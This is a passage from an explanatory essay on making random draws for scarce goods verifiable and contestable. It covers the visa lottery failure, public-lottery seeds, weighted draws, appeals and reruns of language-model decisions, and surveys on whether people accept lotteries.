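The D.C. Circuit explained the cause in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), a lawsuit that some of those winners brought. The department had used a new randomising program that, in the court's words, "didn't randomize". It took petitions in the order in which the computer had stored them, so 98% of the winning petitions dated from 5 and 6 October 2010. The other 2% won because, when petitions arrived very quickly, the storage system left gaps on its hard drives and later filled them with newer petitions, which were then stored among the early ones.

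Managers decided in November 2010 to stop using a commercial statistics package that had worked for years, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011). The contractor that wrote the replacement tested whether the regional limits and the total number of winners were correct, but not whether the order was random. The new software also picked several members of the same families. The contractor that ran the old package had not heard about the change and was preparing to run the draw as usual.

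The department cancelled the results and drew again from the original entries. Some of the first winners sued to keep their places, but the district judge refused to enforce what she called a "botched process", as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *After 'painful' blunder, green card lottery results released today*. Most of the plaintiffs did not win in the second draw, but the appeals court agreed with the judge. It held that the department had been negligent at most, which was not enough to bind the government to its mistake, and that restoring the first winners would be at least as unfair to the winners of the second draw.

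The broken program was almost certainly repeatable, so an auditor who reran it on the same stored petitions would have got the same winners. A commitment to its code would have proved only that the department had used the faulty code. A much simpler check, comparing the winners' application dates with those of the other applicants, would have exposed the error before the department released the results.

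Kroll and colleagues' redesign of this lottery therefore combines replay with inspection. Well before the draw, the department would publish a commitment to its software. It would also publish a commitment to the petitions and a proof that running the software on them gave the announced winners. An oversight body would check that the committed code did what the law required. The seed would combine random numbers from a public ceremony or independent organisations, a value the department had fixed earlier, and something unique to each petition.

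The redesign would also protect winners. Some people suspected that the lottery favoured those who had helped the United States, so a winner could face reprisals. If the draw could be checked, she could show that she had won by chance. The department could still add invented petitions to the pool and give any place they won to whomever it liked. Kroll and colleagues only partly solve this problem, because it is hard to prove that the pool contains no such petitions, though they note that research on secure electronic voting offers methods.

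### Seeds from public events

A seed from outside the office is useful only if families trust its source. Each of the sources that Kroll and colleagues discuss has known weaknesses. Someone can load dice, or chill some of the balls before a draw and pick out the cold ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a "beacon" that published new random data every few minutes. Some people distrusted it because the institute had earlier approved a standard for generating random numbers in which the National Security Agency had very likely planted a secret weakness. Even honest physical draws can be biased. Statisticians found that a man's chance of being called up in the 1969 American draft lottery depended partly on his birth month.

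Each year, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, randomly picks ten voting members of its nominations committee from a pool of volunteers. It takes the seeds from public lotteries. The method comes from *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), and the IETF was still using it in 2025.

The administrator first publishes a numbered list of volunteers and allows time for disputes about who belongs on it. The administrator also announces the exact calculation and names the future events that will supply the randomness. After those events, the administrator joins their results into one line of text and puts it through a hash function, which turns any text into a long number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.

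Eastlake's example has 25 volunteers. Invented events produce a lottery number (9319), a list of winning horses and six numbers from another lottery. The program combines these into one line, hashes it with a counter, divides the result by 25 and adds one to the remainder. This gives 17, so the 17th volunteer, Lee, joins the committee. The program then raises the counter by one, hashes the line again and divides by 24 to pick from the remaining volunteers. Anyone with the published list and the event results can repeat the calculation.

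Eastlake also gives practical advice, some of it based on problems that had actually arisen:

- The seed needs enough possible values. Choosing 10 people from 20 takes about 18 random bits, the equivalent of 18 coin tosses. A four-digit seed has only 10,000 values, so most of the 184,756 possible sets of winners could never come up.
- The last event should supply a large share of the randomness. If nearly all of it is already known, someone with slight influence over the final event could calculate which result would help his friends.
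- Three or four events are enough, because each extra one may be delayed or cancelled. Share prices are a poor choice, since mergers and suspended trading can make it unclear which figure to use.
- Nobody should change the list after publication. Adding one name changes the divisor and may change every winner. It is better to include people whose eligibility is in doubt and skip them if they are drawn and turn out to be ineligible.

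The timing of a draw caused a dispute in July 2025. After feedback from members, the chair of the IETF's nominating committee rescheduled the draw, as he announced in *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025). All four lotteries that supplied the seed, including New Zealand's and the American Powerball, would now take place after 7 July, when the period for contesting the list of volunteers ended. Under the earlier schedule, someone could have contested the list while knowing part of the seed.

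Insiders have rigged public lotteries too. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of the association behind the American game Hot Lotto, who installed software on the computer that controlled the draw and used it to buy winning tickets. Eastlake argues that anyone who rigs a lottery is almost certainly after the prize money and has no interest in the IETF's committee, and a housing office could make the same argument.

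Participants can also produce a seed together. Each person sends the hash of a secret value, everyone then reveals the values, and a program combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one person chose at random. However, the last person to reveal can work out the result first and withhold her value if she dislikes it. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu, 2026) describes a system that lets the draw go ahead without her value and mixes in a public number that does not exist until the deadline has passed. The system runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, but an office could get much the same protection by mixing in the result of the next national lottery draw.

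### Drawing from a published list of outcomes

A programmer can easily check a hash, but it means little to most families. Citizens' assemblies, groups of randomly chosen residents who discuss a public question, have used a method that anyone can watch. Because an assembly has to match the population in features such as age, sex and education, its organisers choose among complete panels that meet quotas for these features instead of simply drawing names. The quotas usually make it impossible to give all volunteers the same chance of selection.

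In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) developed a program that makes volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow. For an assembly in Michigan, they helped the organisers turn its output into 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines then drew the three digits live. Each volunteer could see how many panels they were on, so someone on 90 knew their chance was 9%.

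Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, set two requirements for a transparent draw. Observers should be able to understand each person's chance of being selected and to verify that the draw provides that chance, both without having to think hard about probability. In 11 real selections, the researchers found lists of panels that kept each person's chance almost exactly the same as under the fairest method available.

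A housing office could use the same approach by publishing 1,000 lists of 25 families, identified by number, and putting each family on a share of the lists equal to its chance of selection. The family that scores 0.75 has a chance of about 36% in the weighted lottery, so it would be on about 360 of the lists.

The draw would be easy to watch, but whoever writes the lists still has choices, because many different sets of panels give everyone the same chances. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) criticise the 2021 method for using only a few of the possible panels, so one volunteer's selection can depend heavily on another's. Their program gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability, which leaves organisers no such choice. It worked for 78 of 86 real selections and failed on those with unusually many quotas.

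### A weighted draw that a family can check

The weighted lottery for the 25 homes can also run on a public seed, with a calculation that fits on a pocket calculator once the hash is known. The office first publishes its rule, the families' numbers and their scores, or a commitment to the scores if they are private. It names a future public lottery. After the lottery takes place, the office does the following for each family:

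1. It hashes the winning lottery numbers together with the family's number, then divides the result by the largest value the hash can take. This gives a number u between 0 and 1.
2. It calculates u^(1/w), where w is the family's weight, here its score.
3. It houses the 25 families with the highest results.

Suppose a family has a weight w of 0.3 and its u is 0.70. Its result is u^(1/w), which is 0.70^3.33, or 0.30. If the 25th highest result that year is 0.56, the family does not get a home. The table compares this family with three others.

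| Weight w | u | u^(1/w) | Lowest u that would win | Home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.84 | No |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.84 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.65 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 | Yes |

Raising u to a power above 1 moves it closer to zero, and the effect is stronger for families with low weights. A family scores above a cut-off of t with probability 1 − t^w, where w is its weight. At a cut-off of 0.56, this probability is about 16% for a weight of 0.3 and 41% for a weight of 0.9.

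The method gives exactly the same chances as drawing one family at a time in proportion to the scores. Ranking families by u^(1/w) from highest to lowest gives the same order as ranking them by −ln(u)/w from lowest to highest. The quantity −ln(u)/w behaves like the waiting time until an alarm rings at a rate of w. The chance that a given family's alarm rings first is its w divided by the sum of all the weights. The time already waited doesn't affect how much longer an alarm takes to ring, so after the first alarm the remaining families are in the same position as at the start, and the same argument applies to the next home.

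Because each family's u depends on its own number and not on its place in a queue, an official gains nothing by rearranging the cases. He could still cheat if the list could be changed after the draw. The family in the third row narrowly missed a home, and raising its score from 0.75 to 0.80 would lift its result to 0.57. He could also swap its number for a luckier one. Kroll and colleagues raise this second problem about the visa lottery, where officials could have assigned winning record numbers to people they favoured after the draw. The office therefore has to fix both the scores and the numbers before the draw.

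### What a seed does not settle

A seed makes a result repeatable only if the rest of the system is repeatable. Some companies that host language models let users set a seed, but the answers can still vary with the load on the server. Piccioli and colleagues got different results from identical tax judgments despite a fixed seed. An office that uses such a model can save the model's score for each family and treat it as an input to the draw. The office can then replay the draw exactly, but not the step that produced the score.

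The software that generates the random numbers also matters. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) tested two common random number generators in four widely used Python libraries. Some libraries produced different numbers even when given a generator's complete internal state, which contains far more information than a seed. PyTorch, which many AI developers use, could not reproduce the output of the reference algorithm for one of the generators, Philox. An auditor who rebuilds the office's program with another library could therefore get different winners from the correct seed and wrongly accuse the office of fraud. Recording the exact software versions prevents this, and so does using a standard hash function, which gives the same output in every correct implementation.

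If the office uses a constant seed, such as always hashing 42 with the family's number, a family's u never changes. Suppose a family enters an equal lottery every year for four years, with a 25% chance each time. With a fresh seed each year, the probability that it never wins is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. With a constant seed and the same cut-off, it is 75%, because a family that loses once always loses. Also, if the office numbers families in the order they apply, anyone who knows the seed can calculate which numbers will produce a favourable u and time an application to get one of them.

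A constant seed can also hide an unstable model. For example, one family came 25th in one run of a language model and 31st in another. If the system really does repeat its answers, an office that always uses the seed from the second run will rank the family 31st every time. The ranking will look settled, although it depends on an arbitrarily chosen number.

If several decision-makers share a seed, systemic exclusion can return. In the earlier example of three employers with equal lotteries, only about 42% of applicants got no offer, because the draws were independent. Suppose instead that all three take their seed from the same national lottery and identify applicants by social security number. Each applicant then has the same u at every employer, so the same 25% win all three lotteries and the other 75% get no offer. An auditor who checked only one employer would find nothing wrong. The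 employers can avoid this by adding their own names to the text they hash. Landlords who run the same model on the same files with the same seed face a similar problem, but adding a name won't help them unless it changes the seed the model uses.

Finally, a replay shows what happened but not whether it was right. If a family's file contains an error, the replay will reproduce the same wrong score and the same wrong chance. Rerunning the case with a corrected file raises separate questions about the other families in the draw. Kroll and colleagues state explicitly that procedural regularity does not guarantee that a rule is good policy. An office could publicly commit to an unfair rule, apply it to everyone with a seed nobody could influence, and still meet all four conditions.

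### Running the model many times

An office with an unstable model could run it 100 times with different seeds and report the split, for instance that the family ranked among the top 25 in 43 runs. Replaying a single run cannot show the family how much its result depended on chance.

The split is an estimate, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way for 100 runs and about three for 1,000. The office has to pay for every run.

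The office could run the model many times and take the majority answer, but this helps least when the answers are split almost evenly. If the model answers "eligible" 60% of the time, two single runs disagree in 48% of cases, while two majority votes of 101 runs each disagree in about 4%. If it answers "eligible" 51% of the time, two such votes still disagree in about 49% of cases, so the family's result still depends largely on chance.

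Repeated runs also let a dishonest clerk influence the result by choosing when to stop. He can stop after 10 runs if his friend is ahead, or continue to 200 if she is not. To prevent this, the office has to announce the number of runs in advance and take the seeds from a source it doesn't control, so it still needs most of the procedure for committing to a seed.

Runs that all agree can still all miss the same thing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested language models that check AI-written medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. When the researchers added or altered a fact, the models scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. When the researchers removed a fact, the models did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Combining several votes did not make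 the models usable for finding omissions. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the best version still caught only about 37% of the notes with something missing. If a caseworker has left a disability out of a family's file, a hundred runs may therefore all miss it, and the office would do better to check the file against what the family said.

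## Challenging a decision that included a random draw

If a caseworker has left a disability out of a family's file, the family is probably the only one who can notice. To get the decision changed, the family needs grounds the office will accept and a right to a review. The office then has to decide what to do about the draw it has already held.

### Grounds for a challenge

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong, and so two grounds for contesting it. They call a decision normatively contestable if it doesn't match the truth, for instance when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid. They call it epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x), where d̂(x̃) is the decision the bank made from its file and its model, and d(x) is the decision the same cut-off would give with the person's true details and true probability of repaying. If a bank lends to anyone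 with more than an 80% chance of repaying, it makes an epistemic error when it refuses someone whose real chance is 90%, even if she would have lost her job and defaulted.

An explanation of the model rarely proves either error. Suppose an applicant learns that, for people like her, asking for a larger loan raises the model's estimate of the chance that they will repay. That looks wrong and may well be, but Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with expectations shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere among similar cases, which is true of most models. It does not show whether the model was wrong about her.

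Their definitions cover yes-or-no decisions, so they need a small adjustment for a lottery. The office owes each family the right chance and a sound draw. If it gives a family a 16% chance when the true facts call for 37%, it has made an error even if the family wins. A family's loss is not an error if it had the right chance and the draw was sound.

| Ground | Example | Who is affected if the challenge succeeds |
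|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | The file records two children and the family has four | The family, and any family it displaces |
| Wrong weight | The facts are right, but a visa applicant at the third wage level gets two entries in the draw instead of three | The applicant, and anyone displaced |
| Unlawful rule | The weights favour one ethnic group | Everyone in the round |
| Wrong choice about lots | The office ranked families it could not tell apart, or drew lots between families it could | Everyone whose place the choice affected |
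| Rigged or faulty draw | A clerk ran the draw five times and kept one result | Everyone in the draw |

The table does not include bad luck because the office has no mistake to correct if a family had the right chance in a sound draw and lost. The family can apply again or report that its circumstances have changed.

The ground about lots is the hardest to prove. Disagreement between equally good models, which Freiesleben and colleagues count as evidence against a decision, could help. If 43 out of 100 such models would house a family and 57 would not, a model picked at random from them has at least a 43% chance of being wrong about that family, because 57 models are wrong if the family should be housed and 43 are wrong if it should not.

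They conclude that such a split gives the family a basis for overturning the refusal. That seems too strong when homes are scarce, because a slight majority of the models still favour refusal and dozens of other families may have similar splits. The evidence supports a weaker demand that the office stop treating its ranking as exact. Under *Holmes*, a US housing authority could respond by choosing between equally qualified families by application date, so a family might struggle to persuade a court that the authority had to draw lots.

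People can also raise facts that the model doesn't take into account. For example, a mother may need to move because a violent former partner lives nearby, and the form may not ask about that. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the burden then shifts to the individual to explain why the new fact should change the result. Only a person can weigh such a fact, since the model was never trained on it.

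### Rights to contest and to human review

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits the solely automated decisions it covers unless a contract makes them necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards, so a family refused by a public housing office should check that law first.

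The GDPR hardly explains what contesting a decision involves. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people should be able to see the data on file, test the model with corrected entries, learn how much equally good models disagree about their case, and submit further evidence. This is their interpretation of the regulation, not settled law.

The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed a new version in November 2025, but an early draft of the member states' position seems to have dropped that version, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). The existing rights therefore still apply.

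The UK has already replaced its version through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which generally lets organisations leave significant decisions entirely to a computer, with tighter limits on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give the person information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result. These safeguards don't depend on a contract or consent, so they also cover a public housing office. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

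In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO, then the UK's data protection regulator, said that whoever reviews a decision should have the authority to change it, see all the original facts, consider any new evidence from the person and keep a record. Spot checks by the organisation do not count, because the person has to be able to ask for the review. The organisation must respond within a month, or three months if the request is complex. This guidance was still a draft in November 2026, when, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's successor, the Information Commission, listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

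The British safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Applicants to those employers may therefore have rights that nobody has told them about.

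A reviewer with full power to change the result could bring back the favouritism a lottery is meant to prevent, for example by giving a home to a family because its story moves her. The office can avoid this by giving her full authority over the facts, the weight and the rule, and the power to cancel a faulty draw, but no power to replace an unlucky number. Her review would still be genuine, because correcting a weight can change who gets a home.

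### A fresh draw or the same draw

The easiest remedy to offer is to run the decision again. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of case 70% of the time. An applicant has a 30% chance of approval, and one rerun after a refusal raises it to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Allowing up to three reruns raises it to 76%, although nothing about her case has changed.

Suppose 1,000 people have cases like hers. The model approves about 300 and refuses 700. If 100 of those refused appeal and each gets a rerun, about 30 more win approval. The other 600 had equally good cases but remain refused, perhaps because they didn't know they could appeal or had no time to.

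The alternative is to keep the original draw and correct only the error. For instance, in the weighted draw that a family can check, the family with weight w = 0.3 and random number u = 0.70 had a result of u^(1/w) = 0.30 and missed the cut-off of 0.56.

Suppose the family shows that the office left out a disability and that the family's weight should have been 0.8. With the same u, its result becomes 0.70^(1/0.8), or 0.64, and it should have had a home. If the right weight had been 0.5, the result would have been 0.49 and the family would still have lost. The family would have won with any weight above about 0.62, so the office can tell it how large an error would have changed the outcome.

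Keeping the original draw also gives the family the chance it should have had. At a cut-off of 0.56, the mistaken weight of 0.3 gives a 16% chance of a home and the correct weight of 0.8 gives 37%. If the office instead held a fresh draw at the correct weight whenever such a family lost, the family's overall chance would be 16% plus 37% of the remaining 84%, or 47%. That is a better chance than a family would have if its file had been right from the start.

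If the office has lost the original number, it can hold a smaller draw to make up the difference. A 25% chance works here, because 16% plus a quarter of the remaining 84% is 37%. The office can do this only if it knows what chance it originally gave the family, and an office with an unstable model doesn't know that.

Some lotteries are easier to correct than others. Here the office calculates each u from the family's own number, so correcting one family's weight doesn't change any other family's result. In systematic sampling, where families occupy segments of a line, lengthening one segment shifts all the later ones, so the same random starting point can pick several different winners. An office that expects appeals has a good reason to prefer separate numbers. It should also calculate a number for every eligible family, including those whose scores keep them out of a partial lottery, in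 case a correction later brings one of them in.

A fresh draw is the right remedy when the original draw was unsound, because there is no valid result to preserve. The new draw has to include everyone who entered the first one, as in the 2012 visa lottery, when the State Department drew again from all the original entries.

### The family that would lose its home

Correcting one weight moves the family into the top 25, so the family that came 25th drops to 26th. That family made no mistake and may already have moved in. It would complain that it relied on the office's decision and gave up its old flat, not that the correction is wrong, since it would never have won with accurate files.

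The office could evict the family that received the home through the error, which would restore the correct result but do considerable harm. It could instead let that family stay and give the next vacant home to the family it wronged. This would leave one home fewer for the next lottery. If 100 families enter an equal lottery for 24 homes instead of 25, each family's chance drops from 25% to 24%. That small loss for each family seems better than making one family homeless, although the wronged family has to wait. The office should tell later applicants why there is one home fewer.

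Offices can prevent most of these conflicts by letting families check their files before the draw, when a correction takes nobody's home away. After the draw, a family with a good u knows that a small correction would win it a home, a family with a hopeless u has little reason to report even a serious error, and a winner has no reason to report a mistake in its favour. The office could also make the last two places provisional until the appeal period ends, though this would leave two homes empty for a few weeks.

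### Testing a lottery as a group

A family can rarely tell from its own result that a lottery was unfair. If the announced chance of winning is 30%, most families will lose a fair draw, and about one in six would lose five in a row.

A hundred families who compare results can learn much more than one family can. If each family has a 30% chance, they should expect 30 successes. The standard deviation, or usual spread around that figure, is √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), about 4.6. If only 18 families succeeded, that is 12 fewer than expected, or about 2.6 standard deviations. A fair lottery would produce 18 successes or fewer about 0.5% of the time, so the families have good grounds to demand an investigation.

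The test also works when members had different chances. The expected number of successes is the sum of the members' announced chances. The standard deviation is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over all members, where p is each member's chance. If 50 members had a 15% chance and 50 had 45%, the group should still expect 30 successes, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. This formula slightly overstates the spread when the group makes up much of the pool, because the number of winners is fixed.

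Detecting a small bias takes a much larger group. If the true chance were 27% instead of 30%, it would take about 1,600 people for the expected shortfall to reach 2.6 standard deviations. The test would not detect a clerk who slipped in one friend, so it cannot replace a published seed.

The more common danger is a false alarm. Suppose 1,000 people enter a fair lottery, 300 win and 700 lose. If 10% of the losers and 5% of the winners answer a survey, it reaches 70 losers and 15 winners, which gives a success rate of 18% instead of the true 30%. Choosing the group after seeing the results can also cause a false alarm. If 220 groups each checked their results in a fair lottery, about one would find a shortfall of at least 12 wins in 100 entries. A sound test covers everyone who belonged to a particular group before the draw, such as all the families that one advice centre helped to apply.

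### New York's school lottery

New York City assigns about 150,000 children a year to middle and high schools with a matching algorithm. Families rank up to 12 schools, and when a school has too few places, a random number decides between children in the same priority group. The numbers began to matter much more in the 2021 admissions, after the city dropped many academic entry requirements because of the pandemic. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023), the computer scientist Amélie Marian describes how parents found out what the numbers meant.

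The education department at first refused to release applicants' random numbers, telling parents they would not understand the long strings of characters. It agreed to release them after a parents' group organised requests under the state's freedom of information law. By the 2023 admissions, every applicant could see their number before applying.

The numbers have 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Marian pooled families' results and worked out that the department compared the numbers character by character from the left and ranked the lowest first. The first two characters therefore place a child to within 0.4% of the pool. A number beginning with 3a, for example, ranks in roughly the best 23%.

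Marian then asked families for those two characters, along with the school that had accepted their child and the schools they had ranked higher. Each school's cut-off lay between the worst number it accepted and the best number it refused. The high school survey received 136 answers in 2021, 253 in 2022 and 647 by May 2023.

The respondents were far from typical. Between 7% and 9% were from low-income families, compared with about 72% of applicants. In 2021, 22% of respondents matched with none of the schools they had listed, compared with 7% across the city. That gap is nearly seven standard deviations on the test for groups, but it does not show that anyone rigged the match. Parents had to file a legal request to get a number that year, so the respondents were probably those most upset by the result. Many also lived in districts with more unmatched children.

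The cut-offs are much less vulnerable to this bias because they depend on the order of the numbers, not on how many respondents succeeded. If a school refused one child and accepted another with a worse number in the same priority group, it broke the rule, however unusual the two families were. A biased survey only leaves some schools out. Looking for such pairs is therefore a better check for suspicious parents than counting losses.

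The department had announced that each child would get a new random number for every waiting list. Parents who compared numbers suspected that this had not happened, and in July 2022 the department confirmed that it had not redrawn the numbers for some schools. Children with bad numbers were therefore at a disadvantage again, while some who already had good places received several more offers. A new number is appropriate for a waiting list because it is a new allocation, but not when an office is only correcting a mistake.

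Parents also found in 2022 that a family could get a new lottery number by cancelling its application and starting again. Anyone who knew this could have kept restarting, and ten numbers give a 65% chance of at least one in the best 10%. This was unfair in the same way as rerunning a model on appeal, because only those who asked got a new draw. The department denied that there was a glitch but said it would be fixed.

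According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), officials have defended secrecy about the process partly by arguing that parents would game it. Parents could indeed exploit the loophole only because they could see their numbers, but seeing the numbers is also how they discovered it. Marian adds that a child who knows they have a poor number can avoid spending weeks on essays for schools that are out of reach. At Beacon High School, even applicants with a perfect essay score needed a number in about the best 43%.

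Families still could not check everything. In 2023 the department was not publishing past cut-offs and had refused a request for them, saying that compiling them would require extensive programming. *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* distinguishes doubts about whether an office calculated a match correctly from doubts about whether it used the promised procedure at all, and shows that giving each student suitable feedback can address both without revealing other students' data. In New York, parents had to assemble that feedback themselves.

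### When the reviewer runs the model again

Suppose a language model refuses an application, the applicant appeals, and the reviewer puts the same file through the same model and gets an approval. The approval does not by itself show that the refusal was wrong. If the model approves such cases 30% of the time, three in ten of these appeals would end in approval without anyone finding an error. A second refusal would be equally weak evidence that the first was right.

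If a rerun turns a refusal into an approval, the reviewer can't defend the refusal just because it came first, unless the office announced beforehand that the first run would count and had a reason to let chance decide. The approval has no better support, since it came from the same model and the same facts. The reviewer has learned only that the file did not settle the answer. A rerun alone also falls short of the ICO's draft guidance, under which the reviewer should consider the facts and the person's own evidence.

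If the decision concerns something that every eligible person should receive, such as a disability benefit, the reviewer should read the file and decide. The office also has to look for the same fault in the cases of people who did not appeal. It could run every refused file 20 times and send any with mixed answers to a caseworker. This check would miss less than 0.1% of cases that the model approves 30% of the time, but about 36% of those it approves 5% of the time.

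This is harder when homes are scarce, because the reviewer cannot approve one family without displacing another. The office also has no recorded draw to preserve, only a ranking that might have come out differently an hour later. The reviewer can correct the family's facts and score its need herself under the published criteria, but she cannot say which 25 families the original procedure should have chosen. The office would have to announce a rule and then use it to decide the close cases again, including those of families that never complained.

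## What people accept as a fair use of chance

When an office announces a draw for its close cases, families may dislike it more than the ranking it replaced. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 358 adults in the United States what an organisation should do when two equally good models disagree about someone, in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*. Choosing at random was the least popular answer, even less popular than keeping the first model and ignoring the second.

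### When two good models disagree

Pictures of cats and dogs first showed the participants how equally good models can disagree. Each participant then read about one of eight uses of AI: finding tumours in scans, offering preventive care, putting employees on probation, choosing people for tax audits, upgrading airline seats, moving passengers off a full flight, giving customers early access to an app, or deleting fake reviews. They rated the system's fairness, learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but disagreed with the first about some cases, and rated it again.

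The average rating hardly changed. In an exploratory analysis, agreement that the AI would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, while agreement that using it was appropriate rose by 0.13. People may see little wrong with having to choose between good models. But the researchers never told participants that the models disagreed about them personally, and they expect that doing so would lower the ratings.

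Each participant then made eight choices between two ways of settling the disagreement, some of which carried a small cost, such as $5 on an airline ticket. The table shows how often people chose each option when it was offered. The middle four figures are calculated from the differences between options that the researchers report.

| What to do when the models disagree | How often people chose it |
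|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its answer | 60% |
| Give the person the favourable outcome | 58% |
| Keep using the first model | 42% |
| Give the person the unfavourable outcome | 33% |
| Choose the outcome at random | 28% |

Participants answered the question in their own words before they saw these options. Of the 358, 244 suggested a human and 10 suggested chance, five of them for seat upgrades. In the paired choices, people picked the random option about 11 percentage points more often when the model gave a benefit than when it imposed a burden. The researchers had not predicted this difference, so it needs confirming.

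Meyer and colleagues see a conflict between these answers and the philosophical view that lotteries are fair. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because most philosophers defend lotteries only for scarce goods, and a correct tumour diagnosis is not one. Some of the study's cases involved scarce goods, such as seats on a full flight, but the researchers did not analyse these separately. They also made human experts the standard in their descriptions, where a system counted as good because it usually agreed with the experts. Participants had little reason to doubt the experts, and the descriptions did not mention how often experts disagree.

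The admissions officers in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* were hardly swayed by which model's score they saw, so it may still be sensible to want a person to decide. Because experts are expensive, Meyer and colleagues suggest combining several models to reduce the number of disputed cases and sending a person only those that remain disputed.

### Coin tosses between patients

In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) tested whether people accept chance in cases where many philosophers recommend it. They ran ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the main scenario, a hospital has one free intensive care bed for two people critically injured in a car crash, a 32-year-old man who caused it and a 69-year-old woman who had the right of way. Some students judged whether the reasons for saving each patient were equally strong. Others had to choose between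 saving the man, saving the woman and tossing a coin.

| Decision | Judged the reasons equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the bed | 59% | 17% |
| Who gets the bed, asking what is fairest | 76% | 36% |
| Which of two patients gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to see a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

The students resisted the coin most when lives were at stake. For the article and the evening out, the differences between the two groups were small enough to be due to chance.

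The result still depended on chance when students refused to flip the coin. Of the 48 students in the first experiment who picked a patient, 31 saved the man and 17 saved the woman. If doctors chose as these students did, the woman's survival would depend on who was on duty that night, and her chance of surviving would be about one in three, compared with one in two from a coin flip.

Students' responses depended heavily on how the option was worded, even though all three descriptions fit the same procedure. When Keren and Teigen offered to "toss a coin", 30% of students accepted, compared with 67% for "use a random device" and 78% for giving the patients "an equal chance". Students also rated a coin toss for the kidney more acceptable when the doctor was related to one of the patients, at 5.5 out of 10 compared with 3.7. This fits Stone's argument that lotteries are useful for keeping bad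 reasons out of decisions.

The dislike of lotteries extends beyond students. Keren and Teigen cite a survey of a large representative sample in Switzerland, in which only 26% found a lottery an acceptable way to choose a site for nuclear waste.

### Researchers who applied to a funding lottery

*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey sent to 325 researchers who had applied for Explorer Grants from the Health Research Council of New Zealand. The council awards these grants by lottery among the proposals that pass a panel's check. Of the 126 researchers who replied, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. For other grants, 40% favoured using a lottery and 37% were against it.

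Support for the lottery depended on the applicant's result. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, who knew their results, 78% of the winners approved of the lottery, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. The rejected applicants had never reached the draw, so it had not hurt their chances, and their answers may reflect disappointment with the whole scheme. Only five people who had lost the draw replied, and three of them approved. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about the group most likely to object.

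The 2019 applicants replied before they knew their results. Based on the published totals, 74% of them approved, compared with 55% of the earlier applicants. The 55% is probably too high, because winners were much more likely to reply. Weighting each group by its true size lowers it to about 50%. All these researchers had chosen to apply to a scheme that openly used a lottery, and those who strongly objected may not have applied.

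In their comments, several respondents accepted chance only if the panel had first removed the weak proposals. Ten suggested that other grant schemes use a partial lottery, funding outstanding proposals directly and drawing lots among the rest.

### The French university draws

France abandoned draws for university places after anger over them in the summer of 2017. French law gave anyone who had passed the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam, a right to enrol in an ordinary degree course in their region, and universities could not select for these courses by grades. A national website, Admission post-bac (APB), handled the applications. When a course had too many applicants, the software ranked them by region, by how high they had listed the course and by family situation, then drew lots among those still tied.

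Random draws for 78 courses excluded 3,500 applicants in 2016, and 92 courses used them in 2017, according to Le Monde's *Entrée à l'université* (2017). By mid-July, about 87,000 applicants had no offer across all courses, including those without draws. Le Monde's *APB 2017 a-t-il été si catastrophique ?* (2017) reported only a slight fall in offers for most school-leavers and identified the growing use of draws as the main source of tension that summer.

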